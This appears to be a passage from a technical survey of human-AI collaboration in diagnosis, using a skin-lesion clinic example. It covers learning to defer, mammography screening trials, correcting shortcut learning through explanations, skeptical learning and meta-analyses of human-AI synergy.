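A hospital's deferral system will eventually have to work with a doctor who was not in its training data, such as a temporary replacement. The simplest solution is to treat every newcomer as an average doctor. Suppose that two doctors share the clinic's shifts equally, and that one is right on 95% of type B lesions and the other on 45%. Their average is 70%, above the model's 60%, so the gate would defer type B to both. Deferring only to the first doctor, and using the model on the second doctor's shifts, would raise accuracy on type B from 70% to 77.5% and the clinic's overall accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points.

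*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) trains a gate that takes two inputs, the case and a small sample of the current expert's past answers. A new radiologist could supply the sample by diagnosing a few old scans before starting work. One version of the gate adapts to a new expert with a little extra training. The other processes the whole sample at once and gives more weight to the examples most like the current case, so it can send a photograph of a car to someone who is good at recognizing cars and poor at everything else.

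The main tests used samples of 50 images for everyday photographs and traffic signs and 140 for skin lesions. The gate was trained with ten simulated experts, and the researchers then replaced five of them with new ones. The adaptive gates clearly outperformed one that assumed an average expert when the experts had different strengths, and the advantage shrank as the experts became more alike. When a newcomer supplied no sample, the second version left nearly 99% of cases to the model. In the clinic, this choice, which Tailor and colleagues call safe, would also leave type B to the model, which gets it wrong 40% of the time.

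The method assumes that newcomers come from the same population as the experts it was trained on, as doctors with similar qualifications might. It also needs many experts' answers to learn how experts differ. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a model to generate most of those answers, much as Hemmer, Thede and colleagues did, and comes close to the accuracy of a system trained on every expert's real answers. In its most extreme test, it learned from 20 answers per expert, two for each of ten classes. However, these simulated experts were much easier to summarise than real people. Each was always right on some classes and always wrong on the others, so one answer per class would have revealed everything about them.

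*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate training stage. Cases arrive one at a time, each with a list of the experts on duty, and the system either answers or picks someone from the list. It then gets feedback only on whether the chosen answer was right. If it defers a lesion to one doctor, it gets no information about what another doctor or its own classifier would have said.

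Because of this, the system sometimes has to try options that look inferior, or it would never discover that a doctor had improved. It therefore chooses at random in a small share of cases. Dang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, its total loss over T cases exceeds that of the best fixed rule by an amount that grows no faster than T^(2/3). The average excess per case therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly, since halving the bound takes eight times as many cases.

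The random choices are hard to accept in medicine. With two diagnoses and one doctor on duty, the system has three options, since it can give either diagnosis or defer to the doctor. If it chooses at random in 3% of cases, it calls 1% of lesions benign whatever the photograph shows, which is 20 of the clinic's 2,000 patients. A hospital could allow only experiments that send extra cases to a doctor, but the proof requires the system to try every option.

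### How people decide on deferred cases

All these methods estimate a person's accuracy from answers given outside the system, and they expect the same accuracy on deferred cases. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from wildlife conservation. Some participants were told that the AI had deferred a photograph to them, some were shown the AI's prediction, some were given both and some neither. People were significantly more accurate when they knew about the deferral but did not see the prediction.

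A plausible explanation is that knowing the model has deferred prompts people to look carefully, while seeing its prediction can mislead them because predictions on deferred cases are often wrong. The result also affects which cases the gate should defer. In the clinic, the model keeps type C lesions because it is right 55% of the time and the doctor 50%. If the doctor were right 58% of the time when told that the model had deferred, type C should go to the doctor. A gate trained on answers the doctor gave without that information would still leave type C to the model.

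*Human-AI Collaboration: The Effect of AI Delegation on Human Task Performance and Task Satisfaction* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 196 people. Participants performed better and were more satisfied when an AI model chose which cases to delegate to them, whether or not they knew it was delegating. The researchers attribute both effects to self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do the task. Part of the improvement in performance may come from selection, because a model that delegates well gives people the cases they are likely to get right.

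The two experiments had different results on whether it matters that people know. The difference may lie in the tasks or in how the researchers told participants. Both are small studies of simple tasks, and they do not show how a specialist would react to months of deferred cases. They still give designers reason to test what people in a system are told.

Deferral also changes the mix of cases a person sees. In a laboratory search task, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A gate that sends a doctor mostly suspicious lesions might therefore make the doctor more alert to cancer, while one that sends mostly harmless lesions might make the doctor less alert. In both cases, the doctor's earlier accuracy would be a poor guide to their accuracy on the deferred cases.

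Alves and colleagues raise a related concern about fairness at work. If the system sends the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, that analyst's error rate goes up and may look worse than a weaker colleague's. They suggest regularly giving each expert some randomly chosen cases, so that colleagues can be compared fairly and the system can track changes in their accuracy.

### Mammography: one reader or two

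Breast cancer screening is the best-tested example of using AI to decide how much human attention a case receives. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which a commercial system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the system had marked as suspicious.

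Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, reports that an early analysis showed 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group. Switching from two readers to one could save at most 50% of readings, so a programme would get this reduction if about one mammogram in nine still had two readers. Over the whole trial, radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. They called back 2.1% of women in the AI group for further tests, and 1.9% in the other.

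Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2026, therefore concern interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. The trial was designed to show that the AI procedure was not much worse, and it did. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

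This is strong evidence for the procedure as a whole, but the procedure is not learned deferral. The threshold was fixed in advance and did not account for which mammograms radiologists tend to misread. Mammograms that the AI scored as highly suspicious got a second reader, even if both readers were likely to get them right. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never decided alone. Because the radiologists saw the AI's marks, the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from dividing up the work and how much from the advice.

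The PRAIM study in Germany kept two radiologists reading each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 sites. The AI marked the least suspicious mammograms as normal, and radiologists were free to disagree. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the radiologist got an alert to look again.

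PRAIM's 119 radiologists could choose whether to use the AI, and at least one reader used it for 260,739 of the women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. They called back 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without it. These differences are less certain than MASAI's because PRAIM did not randomly assign women to the two groups. Radiologists may have used the AI more for some kinds of mammogram than others, and statistical adjustments may not fully correct for that. PRAIM also did not measure interval cancers, which take years to appear.

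PRAIM's alert comes after the radiologist has formed a judgement, so it uses both opinions, which deferral cannot do. In this it resembles the review systems discussed earlier. The mark for normal mammograms is closer to a gate, but a radiologist who sees it may look less carefully, and the study was not designed to measure this effect separately.

### CoDoC: a gate trained on clinicians' answers

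CoDoC comes closest to the theory. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google presented it in 2023 in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC adds a gate to an existing diagnostic AI without changing the AI. Training the gate requires only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the correct diagnosis for each past case. From these, the gate learns at which scores clinicians did better than the AI. It sends new cases with those scores to clinicians and lets the AI decide the rest alone.

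A gate of this kind can in principle do better than a single threshold. In the clinic, it could defer type B and keep type C, which no confidence threshold can do. But CoDoC's gate uses only the score, so it must treat two lesions with the same score alike, even if the doctor finds one easy and the other hard.

The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from the British screening programme. It produced 25% fewer false alarms than the programme's usual double reading, missed no more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. They also tested it on chest X-rays for tuberculosis with five commercial AI systems. With three of the five, it produced 5% to 15% fewer false alarms than clinicians alone and missed no more cases.

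All of these results are calculated from past records, on the assumption that clinicians would make the same decision on each deferred case as they did originally. But they originally saw those cases mixed with thousands of easy ones, and no gate had picked them out. The experiments on deferred cases suggest that this difference could make clinicians' decisions better or worse.

| Study | What decides who reads a case | Does the gate learn from clinicians' past answers? | Does the AI decide any case alone? | Type of evidence |
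|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | A fixed threshold on a risk score | No | No | Randomised trial |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists read every case; fixed thresholds trigger a "normal" mark or an alert | No | No | Observational study |
| CoDoC | A trained gate that uses the AI's confidence score | Yes | Yes, every case it does not defer | Simulation on past cases |

CoDoC would also leave no record of what a clinician would have said about the cases the AI decides alone, so the hospital would lack the data it needs to notice when the gate is out of date. The Swedish and German arrangements avoid this problem. Sending clinicians some cases at random, as Alves and colleagues propose for judging analysts, would help.

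Suppose the clinic's model keeps its usual 1,400 lesions of types A and C. The clinic has a doctor check a random 5% of them and follows up those patients until their true diagnoses are known. The model should make seven or eight mistakes on these 70 lesions. After the camera change described earlier, which cut its accuracy on type A to 80%, it would make 16 or 17. With 70 extra readings, the clinic would probably notice the change within one batch of 2,000 patients.

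## Learning together: models that learn from corrected reasoning

If spot checks show that the clinic's model has become less accurate, a deferral system can send more lesions to the doctor, or the developers can retrain the model on new diagnoses. Neither step helps when the model gives right answers for bad reasons, because its diagnoses are already correct. In learning together, the person can correct the model's reasons as well as its answers.

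Punzi and colleagues define learning together as requiring two-way communication and lasting change, so they exclude preference training. Active learning also falls short because the model only requests labels, without giving reasons. In machine teaching, an expert chooses what the model should learn, but the model need not reveal anything in return.

### A ruler in the photograph

*CAMEO* (2026) explains that clinicians place a ruler beside lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often next to malignant lesions. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between rulers and melanoma in ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 skin images. A model trained on these images can learn to use the ruler to predict melanoma.

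Suppose a simple model uses two signals from a photograph to classify a lesion as malignant or benign. The lesion signal is +1 for an irregular border and −1 for a smooth one. The ruler signal is +2 with a ruler and −2 without, because a ruler stands out more than a border. The model multiplies the signals by weights w_L and w_R and adds the results, and training pushes the total towards +1 for malignant lesions and −1 for benign ones. In the training photographs, every malignant lesion has an irregular border and appears with a ruler, and every benign one has a smooth border and appears without a ruler.

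Any weights with w_L + 2w_R = 1 fit these photographs perfectly. Ordinary training that starts both weights at zero raises the stronger signal's weight faster and ends at w_L = 0.2 and w_R = 0.4. The last column shows the scores of a model that ignores the ruler, with w_L = 1 and w_R = 0.

| Photograph | Right answer | Score with the shortcut | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, ruler | Malignant | +1.0 | +1 |
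| Smooth, no ruler | Benign | −1.0 | −1 |
| Irregular, no ruler | Malignant | −0.6 (wrong) | +1 |
| Smooth, ruler | Benign | +0.6 (wrong) | −1 |

The first model classifies every training photograph correctly but fails whenever the ruler and the lesion suggest different diagnoses. Training it on more photographs like the first two would not fix this.

The shortcut also does harm when a doctor reviews the model's answers. The ruler is there because a clinician was worried, so a prediction based on the ruler repeats that worry but looks like a second opinion. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier similarly treated overlapping evidence as new.

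### Correcting the explanation

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced explanatory interactive learning, which has five steps:

1. The model trains on the labelled cases.
2. It predicts some cases, and an explanation method shows which parts of each input mattered most.
3. The person checks the predictions and explanations and corrects them where necessary.
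4. The model trains again, using the corrections.
5. The cycle repeats until the model is good enough or the person's time runs out.

If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, they supply the right label. If only the explanation is wrong, they mark the parts that should not have influenced the prediction, as the doctor in the clinic would mark the ruler. Ordinary active learning gives them no way to make this last correction.

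One way to use this correction is to penalise the model for relying on the marked parts. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the loss

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to class k for image n. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if a person marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the prediction would change if that pixel changed slightly, so the term is large when the model is sensitive to marked pixels. The third term penalizes large values of the model's parameters θ.

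In the ruler example, the model's sensitivity to the ruler is w_R. With a penalty on w_R², only the weights w_L = 1 and w_R = 0 fit the photographs without incurring a penalty.

Teso and Kersting instead add corrected training examples. The system copies the photograph, erases the ruler and keeps the label "malignant". Fitting the original requires w_L + 2w_R = 1 and fitting the copy requires w_L − 2w_R = 1, so w_R must again be 0. This method works with any kind of model, whereas the penalty needs one whose sensitivity can be calculated from derivatives.

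A general preference for simple models cannot replace the doctor's correction. The common L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, would lead to w_L = 0 and w_R = 0.5 because that total is smaller than 1. The model would then rely entirely on the ruler. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) shows that L1 can make a shortcut worse in this way when the shortcut always occurs together with the real signal.

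The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to set. Developers usually tune such settings on held-out cases, but here those cases contain the same rulers, so a model that uses the shortcut still scores well on them. Ross and colleagues recommend making the first two terms about equal in size. If λ₁ is far too large, the model does no better than guessing.

### What corrections achieve in tests

In the simplest experiments, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data. Ross and colleagues put a grey square in a corner of images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the square's shade depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. Their network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. After they penalised reliance on the squares, its test score matched the 96% it achieved on normal digits. In a similar test on pictures of clothing, Teso and Kersting raised accuracy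 from 48% to 82% with one corrected copy of each training picture, and to 85% with three. The corrections in both tests were complete and accurate, which a real person's might not be.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, tested the penalty on a real problem. They trained a network to distinguish healthy sugar-beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus, using images that record many wavelengths of light. The network was 99% accurate, but the explanations showed that it recognised infected leaves mainly by the nutrient jelly they lay on. A biologist ruled that the network should never use the background, and the researchers turned this rule into a mask for every image.

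| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |
| Background replaced with the average of the non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |

The correction appears to have made the network slightly worse on the original images. The other rows show that, before the correction, it relied on something that would be absent outside the laboratory. With two classes, 50% is no better than guessing.

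After the correction, a network trained on ordinary colour images still relied partly on the background, and its accuracy fell from 89% to 87%. On everyday photographs, where many pictures of horses had a text tag in the corner, the correction removed the reliance on the tag but lowered accuracy from 78% to 73%. The biologist also interacted little with the model, giving one rule that applied to every image.

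Results on skin images are mixed. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used photographs in which about half the benign lesions, and none of the malignant ones, had coloured patches beside them. It measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one. On test images without patches, an uncorrected network scored 0.87. The paper's own penalty, which uses a different explanation method from Ross's, raised this to 0.89, while Ross's penalty lowered it to 0.75. Leaving the photographs with patches out of the training set, a simpler fix, gave 0.88, only 0.01 below the paper's penalty.

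Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six methods. None improved accuracy on the ISIC 2019 skin images. Most made the networks rely less on the coloured patches, at least according to the explanation method used in training, but other explanation methods often gave conflicting results. A model can thus learn to produce a clean heat map while still partly relying on the shortcut. The researchers did learn from one corrected network's heat maps that it also used the dark corners of the photographs.

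### When the corrections are wrong

If the doctor in the ruler example mistakenly marked the lesion's border as irrelevant, the penalty would push w_L to 0, and the model would rely on the ruler alone. Friedrich and colleagues tested poor corrections on digits with planted squares, where an uncorrected network was 78.9% accurate. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the corrections covered all or only part of the square, or were arbitrary.

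| Method | Correct | Incomplete | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross's penalty | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Rieger's penalty | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 |
| A penalty using second derivatives | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 |
| Corrected training examples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 |

Arbitrary corrections should have changed nothing, but Rieger's penalty helped almost as much with them as with correct ones, so its gain here can't have come from what the person pointed out. The penalty using second derivatives did a lot of damage. Corrected examples were safe with arbitrary corrections but worked poorly with incomplete ones, because part of the square stayed in the corrected pictures. They also needed many more corrections than Ross's penalty, which needed only a few dozen.

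Theory offers a little protection against unreliable teachers. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) describes an earlier algorithm with an upper limit on its mistakes that depends on how often the teacher departs from the agreed form of feedback, though a hospital would not know in advance how often this will happen.

Heat maps also limit what a person can correct, because they cannot highlight something that is missing. The clinic's model, for example, calls an irregular lesion benign because the picture has no ruler. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by generating an altered picture that changes the model's answer and asking a person whether the true feature has changed. If erasing the ruler turns "malignant" into "benign", the doctor says that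 the lesion is still malignant, and the picture is added to the training set with that label. The doctor does not need to suspect rulers beforehand. Nobody can judge thousands of such pictures, so the method can use an artificial teacher instead of a person.

Explanations also change what people believe about a model. In a questionnaire by Schramowski and colleagues with 106 participants, people trusted an accurate model less when its explanations pointed to the wrong rule. Correcting a model may also change how people view it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) found that people who gave more corrections on tasks with one right answer viewed the system more negatively, although other studies found the opposite on more subjective tasks.

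### Editing concepts and rules

The methods above need retraining before a correction has any effect. In some systems, a person can instead edit the steps that lead to the answer. Suppose the clinic's model gives 2 points for an irregular border, 1 for several colours and 1 for recent growth, and calls a lesion malignant at 2 points or more. A lesion with a smooth border and several colours gets 1 point, so the model calls it benign. The doctor learns from the patient that it has grown recently and corrects that entry, which raises the score to 2 and changes the answer to "malignant" without retraining.

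This kind of edit adds the patient's history, which makes type B lesions so hard for the clinic's original model, but it affects only that patient. If the doctor instead decides that growth should count for 2 points, the new rule applies to every later patient, including those for whom it is wrong.

Punzi and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a question about a picture by writing a short program. To find the colour of the cube to the right of a yellow sphere, the program locates the sphere, selects the objects to its right, picks out the cube and reads its colour. A person can inspect and change any step. Other systems store facts or rules in ordinary language, and people can add or delete them.

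Editing avoids retraining, but someone has to write the rules or facts, and these rarely transfer to another task. A rule is easier to check than a heat map because the person can see exactly what will happen to the next case. This advantage shrinks when a language model applies the rules, since it may not follow them exactly.

### When the model questions the person

Corrections can also run from the model to the person, as in skeptical learning, which Mazzoni and colleagues trace to a 2019 paper by Zeni and colleagues on mislabelling. The model questions the person's label when this score exceeds a set margin:

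$$\text{skepticism}=c(\text{model's label})\times r_{\text{model}}-c(\text{person's label})\times r_{\text{person}}$$

Here c is the model's confidence in a label, and r is the track record of whoever proposed it. Suppose the doctor says "benign", while the model gives "malignant" 80% and "benign" 20%. If 70% of the model's past "malignant" labels and 95% of the doctor's past "benign" labels became final, the result is 0.8 × 0.70 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.37. This exceeds a margin of 0.2, so the system asks the doctor to reconsider.

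Mazzoni and colleagues describe the track record as in this example, but their formula divides the accepted labels by all past cases. If 10% of lesions are malignant, the model's record on "malignant" can never exceed 0.10, while the doctor's record on "benign" might be 0.85. A model that was 90% sure of cancer would then score at most 0.005 and stay silent when the doctor said "benign", which is the disagreement that matters most.

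The record also measures agreement with the person's final decision, which may be wrong. If a doctor keeps refusing good suggestions, the model's record falls and the system prompts the doctor less often. The model also trains on the refused cases, so it learns any mistake the doctor makes consistently. *Talking Back* (2025) describes an extension called FRANK, in which the person can also reject or change the model's explanation.

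BRIDGET, the design that switches between human-led and machine-led phases, gives older cases less weight in the model's record. The model can take over only after seeing a minimum number of cases. Once in charge, it decides a case only if its confidence multiplied by its record reaches a set threshold. Even then, the system sends some of these cases to the person at random, which would be one in ten at a threshold of 0.9. These random checks guard against overreliance and keep supplying human answers that CoDoC's gate would not collect. The person can also take back control if the system calls on them too often.

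BRIDGET has no separately trained gate, because Mazzoni and colleagues assume that the model has become a good approximation of the person. This reduces the data needed but loses much of the benefit of deferral. In the clinic, the model is useful because it is better than the doctor on type A lesions, and a faithful copy of the doctor would not have that advantage.

### Exchanging estimates until both agree

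A person and a model can also exchange estimates without giving reasons. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth, 2024) describes a method in which the model states a probability, the person replies with their own, and the model revises its estimate. They repeat this until the two estimates are close enough.

Each side must be calibrated even when one looks only at cases where the other side has just given a particular estimate. For example, among lesions that the model has put at 40% and the doctor then puts at 70%, 70% must be malignant. If a reply p′ meets this condition, and p was the estimate before it, the average squared error falls by exactly the average squared gap between them:

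$$E[(p-y)^2]-E[(p'-y)^2]=E[(p-p')^2]$$

Here y is 1 for a malignant lesion and 0 for a benign one. For the 200 invented lesions from the discussion of human alignment, the model's estimates of 40% and 60% had an average squared error of 0.24. A doctor who combined them correctly with their own suspicion would reply with 10%, 70%, 80% or 40%, and the error would fall to 0.175. This drop of 0.065 equals the average squared gap between the model's estimates and the doctor's.

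Each reply is therefore at least as accurate as every estimate before it. The exchange must also end, because each round lowers the error by at least 0.001 while the two sides still differ by at least 0.1 on at least 10% of cases. A calibrated first estimate has an error of at most 0.25, so such disagreement can last at most 250 rounds. This is a worst case, but it shows that the guarantee alone does not make the method practical. In another version, the two sides exchange the actions they favour, such as taking a biopsy, and the guarantee concerns the payoff from those actions.

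A doctor and a model can agree without having used everything they know. Suppose the doctor can see one sign and the model another, and a lesion is malignant only when exactly one of the signs is present. If each sign appears in half of all lesions, independently of the other, both will estimate a 50% chance of malignancy every time. They will agree immediately and be right half the time, although they could classify every lesion correctly by sharing whether each sign is present.

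The condition on the person is harder to meet. Developers can adjust a model using records of past exchanges, but they cannot recalibrate a doctor in the same way. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment became less accurate on some cases after seeing the AI's estimate, which could not have happened if they had met the condition.

### Does working with a language model qualify?

Punzi and colleagues do not count ordinary conversation with a language model as learning together, mainly because a user's corrections do not last. Examples in a prompt do not count either, because the communication is one-way. When a model writes out its reasoning and the user corrects it, both sides communicate, but developers usually update such models in separate, curated rounds of training, so the correction does not change the model's parameters.

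Their own survey does not apply this test consistently. Its examples of learning together include language models that consult an editable store of facts, and editing the store changes no parameters either. It also says learning together arises when a programmer and a language model refine code through successive corrections. If an edited store of facts counts as lasting change, a saved correction should count too.

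Chatbots with a memory feature work in much this way, saving notes from one conversation and adding them to the prompt in later ones. If a doctor tells such a system to ignore rulers, the note can affect how it assesses photographs next month. Continual learning, in which the model's parameters change during use, would meet the survey's definition more literally. The exclusion is therefore fair for a chatbot that starts every conversation from scratch, but too broad for a system that keeps corrections and applies them.

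A saved note may not correct the model. The model might write that it ignored the ruler and still give a different answer because of it, just as a heat map can look clean when a model relies on a shortcut. The clinic could test this by submitting each lesion with and without a ruler, before the correction and again some weeks later. If the answers still change with the ruler, the correction has not worked.

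A wrong correction is also easier to remove from a note, which a colleague can read and delete, than from a model's parameters, where nobody can easily find it. However, a note saved for one doctor doesn't help the others, and a shared note spreads one doctor's mistake to everyone. *Clarify* (2024) combines the two approaches by having people describe a trained model's mistakes in plain language and using the descriptions to correct the model itself.

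## Do a person and a model together beat either alone?

The case for hybrid systems rests largely on the hope of synergy, where a person and a model together do better than either alone. The skin-lesion clinic can achieve this in theory, but real teams often have not. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the people, the models or the experiments.

### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task. Out of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 separate comparisons. Some measured accuracy and others error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' g:

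$$g = J\times\frac{\text{team's average score}-\text{baseline's average score}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of about 5 points.

| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
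| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did clearly better with an AI than without one, but on average the stronger of the two working alone did better still. This baseline is a little harsh because it is whichever party scored higher in each experiment. If the two are closely matched, one will come out ahead by luck, and the team has to beat that lucky score.

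Some of the experiments tested different tasks with the same design and an equally accurate AI. The AI was 73% accurate at classifying photographs of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, and the two together reached 90%. The AI was also 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but people alone were 55% accurate, and the two together reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

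The published accuracies support this. In the formula for a reviewed model, p is the chance that a person follows the AI when only the AI is right, and q is the chance that they follow it when only the person is right. If the errors were independent and nobody changed an answer that the AI agreed with, p must have exceeded q by at least 0.65 on the birds and by at most 0.43 on the reviews.

Combining a person and an AI hurt performance when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and seemed to help when it was to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = +0.19). The second figure comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance.

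These studies all appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most tested classifiers or other systems older than today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 update, covers generative AI. Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find and read the experiments, and pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35).

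The second figure is less certain because only 54 of the experiments tested the AI alone. Leaving out the most unusual ones reduces the loss to −0.20. Teams came closer to synergy when the person and the AI divided the work, but those experiments may differ from the others in other ways. The update also excludes papers that have not passed peer review, so it is slow to include studies of the newest models.

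### Whether the experiments let people learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, blame the design of the experiments. They re-analysed the 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study gave participants one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answer after each decision. Only 10 of the 74 studies provided such feedback. Without it, participants have little chance of discovering where the AI tends to fail.

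The table shows the estimated g against the better of the two alone, with 95% intervals.

| Studies | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Those where the AI explained its answers | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Explanations were associated with synergy when people had feedback and with losses when they did not. This may be because explanations are persuasive whether or not the answer is right, so people need feedback to learn which ones to distrust.

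The evidence on feedback is only correlational. The estimate of +0.30 rests on 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had more synergy for another reason. The pattern kept its direction when the researchers adjusted for other study features one at a time, but this does not rule out other explanations. However, most studies reported only average performance over the session, which may hide improvement towards the end.

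Feedback does not always help either. The physicians who tested an invented drug saw what happened to every patient and still believed a meaningless AI label. In many real jobs, people learn the correct answer months later or never.

### Explanations when people and the AI are equally good

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments that provided both feedback and explanations. They had noticed that in earlier studies where explanations seemed to help, the AI was much better than the people. In a study of deceptive reviews, for example, people alone were 51% accurate, the AI 87% and the team 75%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when the AI is wrong.

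They therefore picked cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Each version of each task had about 100 participants, who earned bonuses for high scores and saw the right answer after every case.

On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation reached 88%. Teams were more accurate than either the person or the AI alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations was not significantly better than showing the confidence alone. Explanations written by a person did no better. Another version, which argued for both answers whenever the AI was unsure, made people less likely to agree blindly but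 did not raise their final accuracy.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the formula, they raised both p and q. If m is the share of cases on which only the AI is right and d the share on which only the person is right, the change in the team's accuracy is

$$\Delta T = m\,\Delta p - d\,\Delta q$$

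When the person and the AI are equally accurate, m equals d, so equal rises in p and q cancel out. When the AI is much better, m is larger than d and the same explanations appear to help. These experiments also complicate the argument about feedback, because participants who had both feedback and explanations achieved synergy but did just as well without the explanations.

### What participants knew

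*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that many experiments cannot show that people decided badly, because participants lacked the information to decide well. Even a rational participant would need to know how common each outcome is, how the AI's output relates to it, and how the researchers will score the decision. The score should also reflect what the participant could have known. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain has made a sensible decision, even if it doesn't rain.

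Hullman and colleagues checked 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to justify that conclusion in at least one version of the experiment. Suppose researchers tested the clinic's doctor without revealing that the model is right on 95% of type A lesions and 60% of type B. The doctor would have no reason to follow the model on one type and overrule it on the other, so a poor result would not be evidence of bias.

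This objection concerns why the teams did badly and doesn't change their scores. Real users often lack the same information, so the experiments may still be a fair guide to what happens at work.

### How much room there is for synergy

A person and a model can do better together than either alone only if each is right on some cases that the other gets wrong, and there is a way to tell which one is right. Even a judge who always picked the right answer when either gave it would beat the better of the two by at most the smaller of m and d, the shares of cases on which only one of them is right. In the clinic, that limit is the 223 patients on whom only the model is right.

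For two parties with the same accuracy a, the largest possible gain is

$$a(1-a)(1-\rho)$$

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both parties always fail on the same cases. At 80% accuracy, the limit is 16 percentage points when ρ is 0, 8 points when it is 0.5, and 1.6 points when it is 0.9.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue for a stricter limit on rules that use only the two answers and each party's confidence. They say that no such rule can achieve synergy once the correlation between the parties' errors passes a threshold, because the parties then disagree mostly on cases where both are guessing. For equally accurate parties, the threshold roughly equals their accuracy.

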